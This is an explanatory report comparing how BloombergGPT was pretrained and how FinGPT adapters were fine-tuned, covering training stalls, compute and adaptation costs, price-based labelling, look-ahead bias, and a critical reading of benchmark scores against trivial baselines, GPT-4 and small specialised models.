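Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A value of 8.30 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.3 equally likely tokens.

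After step 115,500, the model kept getting slightly better at predicting text like its training data, but slightly worse at predicting text from July 2022. Its scores on the general tests also fell, but only by a point or two. If the team had validated only on a random sample of their data, as many developers do, they would have seen steady progress. Performance on future text matters more in finance, because users bring the model documents newer than its training data.

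Raising the learning rate might have helped if the model was stuck at a point it needed larger updates to leave, while lowering it had helped the developers of OPT. The team lowered it by a third, went back to step 115,500 and reshuffled the remaining data, which discarded 17,700 steps, or about 82,000 GPU-hours. The validation loss improved suddenly and then flattened again. Across six variants, the team tried still lower learning rates, weaker weight decay, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them, but every variant eventually stalled.

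The BloombergGPT team stopped training at step 146,000 and kept the checkpoint from step 139,200, when the model had trained on 569 billion tokens, or 80% of the data. The team said they stopped because nothing they tried had clearly helped, they were near the end of the training budget, early test results were promising, and the unused text would be valuable for later fine-tuning.

"We should have trained a lot longer," Mann told Snorkel AI, noting that Meta had trained a much smaller Llama model on 1.5 trillion tokens. Wu and colleagues agreed that training for much longer might have helped, but the evidence from the last two weeks suggests that more steps with the same settings would have achieved little. For later models, they planned to try components that had let other developers train stably for longer. A team planning a similar project should decide in advance what it will do when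 the loss stops falling, and reserve enough of its budget to do it.

### What the training cost

The cost of the final run follows from its length:

139,200 steps × 32.5 seconds = 4.52 million seconds, or about 1,257 hours

1,257 hours × 512 GPUs ≈ 643,000 GPU-hours

This is close to the 650,000 that the rounded duration of 53 days gives.

The FinGPT team published two estimates of BloombergGPT's training cost. The first, by Yang and colleagues, was $3 million, based on the whole budget of GPU hours. Liu and colleagues counted only the hours of the final run and priced them at Amazon's rate on 11 July 2023 for the type of machine Bloomberg had rented, which was $32.77 an hour for eight GPUs, or $4.10 each. This gave $2.67 million. The two estimates are close only because the first used more hours at a lower price.

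| GPU-hours | At $2.30 an hour | At $4.10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, 0.65 million | $1.5 million | $2.67 million |
| Whole budget, 1.3 million | $3.0 million | $5.3 million |

The final run's 0.65 million GPU-hours exclude v0, the versions of v1, and the discarded part of v2. The team was near the end of its training budget when it stopped, so the whole project probably used considerably more. Bloomberg has not published the price it paid, and a customer that rents 512 GPUs for months can often negotiate a discount. A reasonable range for the computing cost is therefore $1.5 million to $5.3 million.

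Neither estimate includes staff or data. Wu and colleagues concluded in the Columbia slides that a relatively small team could build a model of about GPT-3's quality if it had enough computing power. But Bloomberg already had its archive, and Mann told Snorkel AI that the company had spent a lot of time centralising its data and improving data extraction and processing. A firm without such an archive would have to pay for this work first, which could easily cost more than the GPUs.

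### What the team left undone

Wu and colleagues reported no instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests and good answers, but they were planning it. In their demonstrations, they instead put solved examples in the input, using ten when they asked the model to name chief executives. Without examples, the model might have responded to a question with a plausible continuation of it rather than an answer.

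The training sequences were also short, at 2,048 tokens each. With an average of 4.9 characters per token, that is about 10,000 characters, or a few pages. The team joined all the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result every 2,048 tokens, so a sequence could begin in the middle of a filing and end in an unrelated web page. An annual report is many times longer than one sequence, so the model could not learn during training to connect a figure in the accounts with a footnote fifty pages later.

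BloombergGPT can accept inputs longer than 2,048 tokens because it handles token order with ALiBi, a method that reduces a token's influence by a fixed amount for each position of distance. But the team tested its predictions on long documents by moving a 2,048-token window through the text, so the test did not measure how well the model handles longer inputs.

The team also did not test how often the model produces biased or offensive text, though they suspected that training on press releases and similar documents would make such text rarer. They had no version of the model trained without FinPile, so they could not tell from this run alone how much the financial text contributed. The Columbia slides list as an open question whether it is better to train on general and financial text together from the start, as Bloomberg did, or to train on general text first and then fine-tune on financial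 text.

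## Adapting an existing open model: FinGPT

FinGPT is a project rather than a single model. It includes programs for collecting financial text, datasets for fine-tuning, and a series of adapters, which are small files of trained parameters that each work with only one base model. FinGPT's developers fine-tune existing models instead of pretraining their own. One of their fine-tuning runs takes hours on one machine, whereas Bloomberg's pretraining took weeks on 64.

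FinGPT's versions use different base models, so a score for "FinGPT" means little without a version number. The AI4Finance Foundation built version 3.1 on Tsinghua University's Chinese and English model ChatGLM2-6B, version 3.2 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and version 3.3 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Four layers and 34 sources

Yang and colleagues divided the framework into four layers:

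- The source layer downloads the raw text.
- The data engineering layer cleans and filters the text.
- The model layer holds a base model and the methods for fine-tuning it. It can also call a commercial model over the internet.
- The application layer contains demonstrations, such as the robo-advisor and the trading signals.

A team can replace one layer and keep the rest, so when a better base model appears, the team can fine-tune it on the same cleaned text. In *FinGPT Forecaster*, Yang (2024) later added a layer of standard tasks between the models and the applications. Developers use these tasks to compare models before building applications.

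Liu and colleagues described the sources in detail:

| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 19 | Yahoo, Reuters, Seeking Alpha, CNBC, Sina, CCTV |
| Social media | 7 | Twitter, Reddit, StockTwits, Weibo |
| Filings | 2 | The SEC's website, and Juchao for companies listed in Shenzhen |
| Research datasets | 6 | Financial PhraseBank, StockNet |

Only five of the 19 news sources are listed as accepting a date range. The others return their latest items, so a team can start collecting today but will struggle to recover older news. Coverage is also uneven. For six large American technology companies, seven news sites supplied 843,191 documents, of which 55% came from Yahoo and 2% from Reuters. Amazon had more than three times as many documents as Netflix.

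The cleaning procedure in the first paper came from an older kind of software. It included cutting words down to their stems and removing "stop words", which are very common words. Those steps help a program that counts words, but a language model relies on word order and endings, and common lists of stop words include "not", "up" and "down". Liu and colleagues left both steps out of their version:

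1. The program standardises spaces and line breaks, and removes web links, unusual characters and excessively long words.
2. It discards documents that are very short or very long, contain many symbols, or repeat the same words and sentences.
3. It scores each document for perplexity and for language, and discards those that fail.
4. It removes duplicates and near-duplicates.
5. The base model's own tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens.

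Anyone who reuses this pipeline should check the filter settings, because Liu and colleagues don't give the thresholds. A length limit that suits news, for example, would remove annual reports. They also write that they remove documents with low perplexity, which are the ones a language model predicts most easily. Data teams normally remove documents with high perplexity, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but the code needs checking.

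### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns turns a list *x* of *n* numbers into a list of *m* numbers, written *Wx*. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry, so the new matrix is *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* has as many entries as *W*. The computer has to store a gradient for each entry, and usually running averages of the gradients too.

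LoRA builds the change from two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is an *m* × *r* matrix and *A* is an *r* × *n* matrix, so their product has the same shape as *W* and can be added to it. The developer chooses *r*, which is called the rank. Training keeps *W* frozen and adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together have *r*(*m* + *n*) entries, compared with *mn* in *W*.

For an input *x*, the adapted matrix gives *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). *A* reduces *x* to *r* numbers, and *B* expands those into a correction to the original output. With a rank of 8, everything the model learns from the financial examples has to act through eight numbers at each adapted matrix. That is often enough to teach a model a format or a set of labels, but it is restrictive for teaching a large body of new facts.

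*B* normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like its base. The software multiplies *BA* by a constant, α/*r*. Liu and colleagues used a rank *r* of 8 and an α of 16, which doubles *BA*.

Yang and colleagues did not name the base model or the rank behind their drop from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million trainable parameters, but the numbers are enough to identify both. ChatGLM-6B, the predecessor of ChatGLM2, has about 6.17 billion parameters in 28 layers. Each layer has a matrix that prepares the input for attention, the step in which a token draws information from other tokens. This matrix takes 4,096 numbers and produces 12,288. At a rank of 8:

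*A*: 8 × 4,096 = 32,768

*B*: 12,288 × 8 = 98,304

One layer: 32,768 + 98,304 = 131,072

All 28 layers: 28 × 131,072 = 3,670,016

The result matches the published figure, and Liu and colleagues stated that they used rank 8 in their experiments. ChatGLM2-6B has a smaller attention matrix and would give 1.95 million trainable parameters at the same rank, while the usual LoRA set-up for a 7-billion-parameter Llama gives 4.19 million, so neither fits. The base model was therefore almost certainly ChatGLM-6B, although this is an inference.

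The adapter's 3.67 million parameters take up about 7 megabytes when stored at 16 bits each, compared with about 12 gigabytes for the base model. A firm could keep separate adapters for its American and Chinese markets and load either onto one copy of the base model. Liu and colleagues also argue that adapters protect privacy, because users can train one on their own documents without handing them over.

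QLoRA reduces the memory further by storing the frozen matrices at lower precision, typically 4 bits per number. This let Liu and colleagues adapt ChatGLM2 on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The adapted model scored noticeably lower on sentiment analysis, while the score of an 8-bit version barely dropped.

### What an adaptation costs

The first paper gave no calculation for its figure of less than $300. Liu and colleagues later calculated a cost of $262.40, based on eight A100 GPUs running for eight hours (64 GPU-hours) at $4.10 per GPU-hour. The project has since published several lower figures, all for computing costs only.

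| Run | Hardware and time | Hourly price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' estimate | 8 A100s, 8 hours | $4.10 per GPU | $262.40 |
| Llama 2, in Yang's talk | 1 A100, 16 hours | $4.10 | $65.60 |
| FinGPT 3.2 (Llama 2, 7 billion) | 1 A100, 5.5 hours | $4.10 | $22.55 |
| FinGPT 3.3 (Llama 2, 13 billion) | 1 RTX 3090, 17.25 hours | $1.00 (assumed) | $17.25 |
| ChatGLM2 with QLoRA | 1 RTX 3090, 4.15 hours | $1.00 (assumed) | $4.15 |

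The computing is cheap by any of these figures, but it is a small part of the expense. The figures leave out the base model's pretraining, which Liu and colleagues put at $4.23 million for Meta's LLaMA, as well as failed runs, testing, staff and the cost of running the finished model. Data can cost more than training. A year of the data service FinnHub costs $1,825 at the top price Liu and colleagues list, $5 a day, or about as much as seven of the $262 runs.

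The FinGPT project recommends monthly or weekly updates to keep pace with markets. At $262 a run, monthly updates would cost about $3,100 a year and weekly updates about $13,600. Columbia University now cautions that $262 was the cost of one experiment at July 2023 prices and is not a general cost per update.

Yang's talk includes a more misleading comparison, a drop in cost from $1,000,000 to $65.60. The first figure is his estimate for training a specialised model from scratch, including data and staff, while the second covers only GPU time.

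### Labels from share prices

Fine-tuning a model to judge news requires examples with correct answers. Liu and colleagues derived the answers from market price changes, using the 2% rule described earlier. They collected 582,734 news items about S&P 500 companies, trained on those dated up to 1 November 2021 and tested on the later ones. The rule labelled about 42% of the items positive, 37% negative and 21% neutral.

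Given these proportions, many of the labels probably record price movements that had nothing to do with the article. In the Financial PhraseBank, human annotators labelled 59% of the sentences neutral. The two collections contain different texts, but it is hard to believe that four out of five news items about large American companies matter enough to move the shares by 2%. Liu and colleagues also do not state the interval over which they measured the price change, and a longer interval would include more unrelated movement.

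Suppose a company wins a large contract and its shares fall 2.4% over the next five trading days, while bad inflation figures push the whole market down 5%. The rule labels the contract news negative, and fine-tuning teaches the model that winning contracts is bad for a company.

A market-adjusted label subtracts the part of the move that the market explains:

adjusted return = share's return − β × market's return

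Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 1 tends to rise or fall by the same percentage as the market.

| Label | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw price | −2.4% | Negative |
| Adjusted, β = 1 | −2.4% − (1 × −5%) = +2.6% | Positive |
| Adjusted, β = 0.4 | −2.4% − (0.4 × −5%) = −0.4% | Neutral |

The adjustment removes the worst error, but it makes the label depend on an estimate of β, and the same price move can give a low-β share, such as an electricity company's, a different label from a high-β share. The S&P 500 lost about a fifth of its value in 2022, which is part of Liu and colleagues' test period, so their labels for that year probably contain many such errors.

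Market adjustment does not help when the disturbance affects only one industry or one company. A fall in the oil price moves the shares of all oil producers, and correcting for it requires an industry index as well. If a company announces a contract and the resignation of its finance director on the same day, no index can separate the two effects. Shares often fall after good results because investors had expected better ones, and the article may not mention what they expected. A fixed 2% threshold also treats stable and volatile shares alike.

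Even an accurate label can go out of date. Liu and colleagues give the example of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Before 2022, investors welcomed news that it was expanding its metaverse project. In 2022 they sold the shares on similar news, after rising interest rates had reduced the present value of distant profits. Liu and colleagues reasonably use this to argue for frequent updates, but it also means that a model trained on price labels learns how investors reacted during its training period. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting to market trends and plan to look for other indicators.

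### Reinforcement learning on stock prices

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Yang and colleagues proposed using stock prices instead of human preferences, since prices respond to news every day and provide free feedback. They called the method reinforcement learning on stock prices.

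Liu and colleagues describe doing something simpler. They gave the model a news item with the price-based label as the correct answer, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model would answer first and then receive a reward, for example the share's return if it answered "positive" and minus that return if it answered "negative". Such a reward would make a 10% move count for more than a 2.1% move, whereas under the three labels both count the same. It would still include all the noise in the price. Columbia's name for the method, "market-derived supervision", is more accurate than the original one.

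The prompt did not match the labels either. It required an answer in one of seven grades, from "strong negative" to "strong positive", with short reasons, but the price rule produces only three classes and no reasons.

The better-known FinGPT models do not depend on price labels. The scores most often quoted for FinGPT come from Liu and colleagues' second experiment, which merged four datasets of news and tweets that were already labelled. ChatGPT had labelled one of the four, giving a grade and a reason for each of some 20,000 news items. The foundation lists its models trained on price labels separately, as adaptations for the Chinese market.

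### The instruction-tuning benchmark

In October 2023 Neng Wang of the University of California, Los Angeles, working with Yang and other colleagues, compared six open base models as starting points for FinGPT: Llama 2, Falcon, BLOOM, MPT, ChatGLM2 and Qwen, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Each training example consisted of an instruction, an input text and the correct answer. The team used LoRA with a rank of 8 throughout and limited each example to 512 tokens, about a page, so the benchmark covers sentences and headlines but not long filings.

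The benchmark has three stages.

The team trained a separate adapter for each model on each of four tasks: classifying sentiment, answering questions about gold headlines, finding names, and extracting relations, such as which company owns another. They made eight passes through most datasets but 50 through the names dataset, which had only 609 examples. Llama 2 had the best average rank, while BLOOM was best at finding names and worst at sentiment.

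Each model then learned all the tasks at once, with extra copies of the examples from the smaller datasets. Learning one task can damage performance on another, which is called task interference. It was mild for most models, which gained or lost about a point on sentiment, but BLOOM lost nearly five. Relation extraction improved by 15 to 36 points, though this may have had little to do with the other tasks. The team suspected that the single-task models had trained too little on relations, and the combined data also included a multiple-choice version of the same task. Llama 2 gained either half a point or four points at recognising names, because the paper gives its single-task score as 67.3 in one table and 63.7 in another.

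In the last stage, the models were trained on tasks involving headlines, names and relations, then tested on sentiment, which they had not been trained on. At first, they invented answers or ignored the options given. The team rewrote the training tasks as multiple-choice questions, used ChatGPT to write ten differently worded instructions for each, and shuffled the order of the options. The team also removed all neutral examples from the test, because the models could not reliably tell neutral from positive or negative.

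ChatGLM2 and Falcon did best. ChatGLM2 had an advantage because it was the only one of the six models already trained for chat. BLOOM and Qwen both scored 57.6 on one dataset and 51.7 on the other. A program that always answered "positive" would score about 58 and 51 on test sets with the label proportions Liu and colleagues published, so these two models had learned almost nothing transferable.

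The sentiment task was also not wholly unseen, because the team saved a copy of each model every 100 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on sentiment examples. A firm that wants to know how an adapter will handle a new kind of request should choose the version without using examples of that kind.

The team put the total cost at $302.40, for 90 hours at $3.36 an hour, or $8.40 for each of the 36 training jobs. This is correct only if $3.36 was the hourly price of the whole machine, which had four RTX 3090s. If it was the price of one GPU, the total was four times as high.

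### How FinGPT-Forecaster is built

The developers fine-tuned the Forecaster from the chat version of Llama 2, using weekly snapshots of the 30 Dow Jones companies from May 2023 to May 2024. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the training data, according to *fingpt forecaster llama3 lora*, the Hugging Face description of a version that an outside developer retrained on Llama 3. One snapshot per company per week would give about 1,560 examples, but fewer independent ones, because the same market conditions affect all 30 companies in any week. American shares also mostly did well during that period.

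For the retraining on Llama 2, described in Hugging Face's *fingpt forecaster llama2 lora*, the same developer reserved a fifth of the examples for testing and masked the prompt, so the loss counted only the answer's tokens. The adapter therefore learned to write an analysis and a forecast in GPT-4's format, without using its small capacity to predict the news items in the input.

The value of the forecasts depends partly on whether GPT-4 had the actual price movements when it wrote the training answers. If it did not, the adapter learned to imitate GPT-4's guesses. If the developers supplied them, the adapter learned to give fluent reasons for moves that nobody could have foreseen from the news. The later section on trading covers whether the forecasts beat chance.

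The public demo, whose code is on Hugging Face, picks news at random and also samples the model's words at random, so its forecasts can differ even when the news is identical. The developers suggest turning off the random word sampling. To save money, they run the demo at 8-bit precision on a cheaper GPU, which they warn may reduce its quality.

When a user enters a past date, two faults in the demo's code cause look-ahead bias, which means that a test on the past uses information that was not available at the time. First, the company introduction gives the market capitalisation on the day the user runs the program. Second, the program picks the accounts for the most recent quarter that ended on or before the chosen date, although companies publish their accounts weeks after a quarter ends. For 5 April 2024 it would supply figures for the quarter to 31 March, which most companies had not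 yet released. Live forecasts are unaffected, but anyone who measures the demo's record by entering old dates will get results that are too good.

### Two lines of development since 2023

Columbia's research group, where much of the early work took place, stopped contributing to the foundation's FinGPT repository in November 2023. The university notes that the repository and its later research have separate histories. In 2026, the name FinGPT may refer to either.

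The foundation's main new project was FinRobot, a platform for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One agent directs the work, another prepares data, and others analyse text or figures. FinGPT is one component, alongside reinforcement learning for allocating portfolios and older machine-learning methods. The platform tries general models first and switches to fine-tuned ones only if the results are poor, although its developers had started FinGPT a year earlier on the claim that general models handle finance badly.

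Columbia's work continued along several lines:

- FinGPT-HPC (2024) looked for ways to make both pretraining and fine-tuning cheaper, using low-rank matrices, lower precision and better use of GPUs.
- FinLoRA (2025) applied LoRA to financial models stored at reduced precision.
- The FinGPT search agents (2024) retrieve information from a person's own files and chosen sources, or from an institution's private databases.
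- A 2025 paper on multimodal models surveyed the progress and problems of financial models that handle more than text.

The search agents are the clearest change of direction, since they fetch new information when a user asks, so the model doesn't need retraining. The FinGPT documentation (2026) describes agents that read a folder of documents on the user's computer and write a report from them, and includes a roadmap dated early 2026.

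### What is still maintained

The code is still open and receives changes. By November 2025 FinGPT was the most popular project of the AI4Finance Foundation (2025), whose GitHub page later showed an update on 20 March 2026. In April the foundation released version 1.0.0, but the announcement, reproduced in NewReleases' *FinGPT v1.0.0*, describes the software in general terms and mentions no new model. The latest recorded change was on 11 May 2026, according to beam's *Is AI4Finance-Foundation/FinGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), which reports 46 contributors.

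The models are much older than the code. Yang and colleagues have published 11 adapters on Hugging Face:

| Purpose | Base model | Last updated |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | Llama 3, 8 billion | October 2024 |
| Several tasks | Llama 2, Falcon, BLOOM, MPT, ChatGLM2, Qwen (one adapter each) | October to November 2023 |
| Sentiment | Llama 2, 13 billion; InternLM, 20 billion | November 2023 |
| Forecasts, Dow Jones companies | Llama 2, 7 billion | June 2024 |
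| Forecasts, Chinese companies | Llama 2, 7 billion | April 2024 |

The newest adapter is more than two years old, and most of the adapters are built on 2023 base models that their developers have long since replaced. The method and much of the code are still usable, but a firm starting in late 2026 would do better to fine-tune a current open model than to adopt one of these. It would also need to repeat the benchmark's comparison with current models, because the ranking of the 2023 models does not carry over to their successors.

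The licences differ by component. The FinGPT code is under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, although the project's disclaimer describes the code as shared for academic purposes. FinRobot's code is under Apache 2.0, which is also permissive, and Hugging Face lists the Forecaster adapter under the same licence. But the adapter only works with Llama 2, so a firm that uses the Forecaster also has to comply with Meta's licence for that model.

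## Comparing test scores with general-purpose models

Whether a firm should fine-tune a model for finance, or train one from scratch as Bloomberg did, depends on how much better it performs than a general-purpose model with no extra training. Both projects have published scores, but several are weaker evidence than they appear.

### BloombergGPT against three open models

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with the open general-purpose models GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, which have 20, 66 and 176 billion parameters. They used five public finance datasets and twelve internal ones. Five of the internal datasets tested sentiment and seven tested finding names. They also reused the documents from the name datasets to test ticker linking.

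Every model received the same prompts, with five solved examples for the sentiment and headline tasks and twenty for the name-recognition task. For ConvFinQA, a public set of linked questions about earnings reports, the prompt included the earlier questions in the conversation and their correct answers.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.41 | 30.06 | 27.88 | 36.31 |
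| Sentiment, news and microblogs (FiQA) | 75.07 | 50.59 | 51.60 | 53.12 |
| Sentiment, news (Financial PhraseBank) | 51.07 | 44.64 | 48.67 | 50.25 |
| Gold headlines | 82.20 | 73.22 | 79.41 | 76.51 |
| Names in credit agreements | 60.82 | 60.98 | 57.49 | 55.56 |
| Internal sentiment, average of 5 | 62.47 | 29.23 | 35.76 | 33.39 |
| Internal name-finding, average of 7 | 62.63 | 59.75 | 58.09 | 64.83 |
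| Internal ticker linking, average of 7 | 64.83 | 39.26 | 58.79 | 45.43 |

The ConvFinQA figures are percentages of exactly correct answers, and the rest are F1 scores.

Wu and colleagues also give a win rate, the share of one-to-one comparisons that a model wins. BloombergGPT won 14 of 15 on the public tests, or 0.93. A win rate doesn't account for margins. BloombergGPT's one loss, to GPT-NeoX on the names test, was by 0.16 points on only 98 sentences and 311 names, so it was effectively a tie. Its win over BLOOM on the PhraseBank was by 0.82 points on 970 sentences. A model that gets about half of those right has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 970), or 1.6 points, so that win is weak evidence too. But the 22-point lead on FiQA is far too large to be chance.

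BLOOM won six of the seven internal name-finding tests. BloombergGPT came last on company filings, with 58.84 against 64.88 for BLOOM. This is surprising because BloombergGPT had its largest lead at predicting unseen text on filings.

Ticker linking is the best evidence that the financial text taught the model something. BLOOM found names better than BloombergGPT did but fell far behind when it had to produce tickers, which requires knowing that Intel trades as INTC. The margin over OPT-66B was smaller. OPT came within three points on filings and transcripts, and it won on social media, where people often type the ticker themselves. (The paper's text credits that win to BLOOM, but its scores show that it was OPT.)

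On general tests, BloombergGPT performed about as well as open models of similar size. It averaged 39.18 on MMLU, a 57-subject test, compared with 39.13 for BLOOM and 43.9 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. On the group of MMLU subjects that includes finance and accounting, BloombergGPT scored 46.36, BLOOM 46.48 and GPT-3 48.8. Financial text made up half of BloombergGPT's training data but gave it no visible advantage on this group, although the group also contains many unrelated subjects.

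### Checking a score against a trivial baseline

In the earlier example of 100 headlines, always answering "neutral" earned a weighted F1 of 45, so a reader should work out this trivial baseline before judging any score. Suppose the commonest label makes up a share *p* of the test set. A program that always gives that label has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1 on it, and therefore an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). It scores zero on every other label. Weighting by size gives

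trivial weighted F1 = *p* × 2*p*/(1 + *p*) = 2*p*²/(1 + *p*)

The PhraseBank test set that Wu and colleagues drew has 970 sentences, of which 577 (59.5%) are neutral. A program that labelled every sentence neutral would get a weighted F1 score of 44.4. GPT-NeoX scored about the same, at 44.64, and BloombergGPT scored less than seven points above that baseline.

The next table applies the formula to all the sentiment and headline tests. The headline test asks nine yes-or-no questions, so its baseline is the score from always giving the more common answer to each question, averaged over the nine.

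| Test | Commonest label | Trivial score | BloombergGPT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 59% neutral | 44.4 | 51.07 | 50.25 |
| FiQA | 60% positive | 45.0 | 75.07 | 53.12 |
| Gold headlines | varies by question | 75.8 | 82.20 | 79.41 |
| Internal: company news | 87% neutral | 81.0 | 79.63 | 20.98 |
| Internal: company social media | 83% neutral | 75.3 | 72.40 | 71.36 |
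| Internal: company transcripts | 75% neutral | 64.3 | 65.06 | 37.58 |
| Internal: environmental and social news | 53% neutral | 36.7 | 46.12 | 31.44 |
| Internal: country news | 60% neutral | 45.0 | 49.14 | 17.41 |
| Internal average | | 60.5 | 62.47 | 35.76 |

The published shares for the internal tests are whole percentages, so those trivial scores could be off by up to 0.7 points.

BloombergGPT scored below the trivial program on company news and social media, and averaged only two points above it across the five internal tests. Its score of 82.20 on the Headline test also looks less impressive next to the program's 75.8. BloombergGPT clearly beat both the rival models and the trivial program on only two sentiment tests, FiQA and the internal test on environmental and social news.

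A model that scores below the baseline can still be useful. A program that always answers "neutral" finds none of the stories an investor would want to see, while BloombergGPT may have found many of them along with some false alarms. Weighted F1 hides this difference because it gives so much weight to the neutral class. Precision and recall for the positive and negative classes would show it, but Wu and colleagues published only the combined score. A buyer should ask a vendor for the per-class figures.

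GPT-NeoX, one of the rival models, scored 14.17 on the internal company news test, where guessing at random among the three labels would score about 43. To score as low as 14, a model has to miss more than nine in ten of the neutral stories. The solved examples in the prompt should have pushed GPT-NeoX towards answering "neutral". If they had the same mix of labels as the test set, which was 87% neutral, all five would have been neutral in about half of the prompts (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

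The three general-purpose models scored between 66 and 71 on social media posts, which are only 15 to 20 tokens long, but did much worse on longer texts. Ignorance of finance does not explain that drop. Most likely, the prompt format or the way the test extracted answers did not suit these models when the examples were long. Wu and colleagues deliberately avoided tuning prompts for any one model, which is fair, but this means BloombergGPT's 27-point lead on internal sentiment probably reflects the prompt more than knowledge of finance. Testers need to find out why a rival scored below random guessing before they count the result as a win.

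### Other limits of Bloomberg's tests

Several features of the design affect how far the scores carry over to real use.

- The models answered directly, without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps first. This probably lowered the scores on ConvFinQA, whose questions need arithmetic.
- For tests with fixed options, Wu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the model's answer. They took the option with the highest probability, or divided that probability by how likely the option was after the bare word "Answer:", or divided it by the option's length in tokens. They then reported the best result for each model and test. A user has to pick one method in advance and should expect slightly lower scores.
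- FinPile probably contains the text of the internal test documents, though not their labels. The rivals may have trained on some of the same text from the web, but BloombergGPT is likely to have seen more of it.
- The PhraseBank, FiQA and headline datasets had no suitable official test set, so Wu and colleagues drew their own at random. Other researchers' scores on these datasets come from different sentences.

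The largest gap in the comparison is the lack of a control model trained in the same way on general text alone. BloombergGPT differed from the models it was compared with in much more than its financial dataset, FinPile. It used three times as much computing power as GPT-NeoX and 1.4 times as much as OPT-66B. BLOOM used more than twice as much as BloombergGPT, but only about a third of its text was English. BloombergGPT also had the most training tokens of the four and its own tokenizer. Any of these differences could account for part of its lead. A full-size control would have taken roughly another 650,000 GPU-hours, but two much smaller models, trained with and without FinPile, could have given an early estimate of how much the financial text helped.

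### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper came out. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), by Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, compares GPT-4's results with BloombergGPT's published scores and those of small models each trained for one task.

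| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, PhraseBank | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 (FinBERT) |
| Sentiment, FiQA | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Gold headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 (BERT) |
| Names in credit agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 (CRF) |
| Questions on earnings reports, ConvFinQA | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 (FinQANet) |
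| Relations between names in filings | not tested | 29.5 | 46.9 | 56.3 (LUKE) |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five shared tasks, including by 35 points on the PhraseBank and 33 on ConvFinQA, but lost on named-entity recognition. Li and colleagues wrote that both OpenAI models did better than BloombergGPT on financial tasks. That overstates ChatGPT's results, since it scored seven points below BloombergGPT on headlines and nine below on named-entity recognition.

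Li and colleagues used a version of the headline dataset with six questions instead of nine. Always giving the more common answer scores very well on the three missing questions, so dropping them lowers that baseline from 75.8 to about 70.7, using Bloomberg's label counts. GPT-4 therefore scored about 15 points above its baseline and BloombergGPT about 6 points above its own, a much bigger gap than the one between their raw scores.

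The ConvFinQA test was also harder for GPT-4, which still scored much higher than BloombergGPT. Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT the correct answers to earlier questions in each conversation, whereas Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, so one mistake could lead to others.

GPT-4 may have trained on the public datasets, which have been online for years with their labels attached, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. This is a bigger worry than the unlabelled documents in FinPile, because a model that has seen the labels can remember them. That could have inflated GPT-4's scores on the older sentiment datasets. It is less likely to explain all of GPT-4's lead on ConvFinQA, where the model has to work out a figure from a long table and its own previous answers.

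ConvFinQA also shows that BloombergGPT was far from replacing an analyst. It answered 43.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for members of the public and 89.4% for finance experts. Bloomberg's test did not ask models to write out their steps. Asking GPT-4 to do so raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 78.0% on FinQA, a related dataset of single questions. Some of the remaining errors were basic. For one question, ChatGPT found the right three figures, $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million, but added them up to $3,672 million instead of $2,672 million.

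GPT-4, which was available by subscription and had no specialised financial training, did better on most of the tasks than BloombergGPT, which had cost millions to build. That result is useful to a buyer, but it does not prove that financial pretraining was worthless. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, and it had trained the model to follow instructions, which Bloomberg had not yet done with its own. A comparison of two models that differed only in financial pretraining could still have shown a benefit.

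Small specialised models, shown in the last column of the table, can beat much larger ones, but only on text like their training examples. BERT, which is far smaller than GPT-4, beat it by nine points on headlines after training on examples of that one task. On names, the best result came from a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method for labelling sequences of words. It scored 82.7 after training on similar credit agreements but only 17.2 after training on general news.

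### FinGPT's scores

FinGPT's developers report much higher scores than BloombergGPT's. According to Neng Wang and colleagues, the six fine-tuned models in their benchmark scored between 81.0 and 87.2 on the PhraseBank, between 93.0 and 94.2 on gold headlines, and between 61.5 and 72.9 on identifying names. They scored between 57.3 and 64.9 on news items labelled by ChatGPT, where a high score means agreeing with ChatGPT.

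These scores don't show that a $17 adapter is better than BloombergGPT. The adapters had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same datasets, including 3,634 PhraseBank sentences, whereas BloombergGPT was given five examples in its prompt. The two teams also used different test sentences. The small models that Li and colleagues listed are a more useful comparison. The best FinGPT model, with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same as FinBERT on the PhraseBank and slightly lower than BERT on headlines. If a firm needs only one of these labels, the smaller model is cheaper to run.

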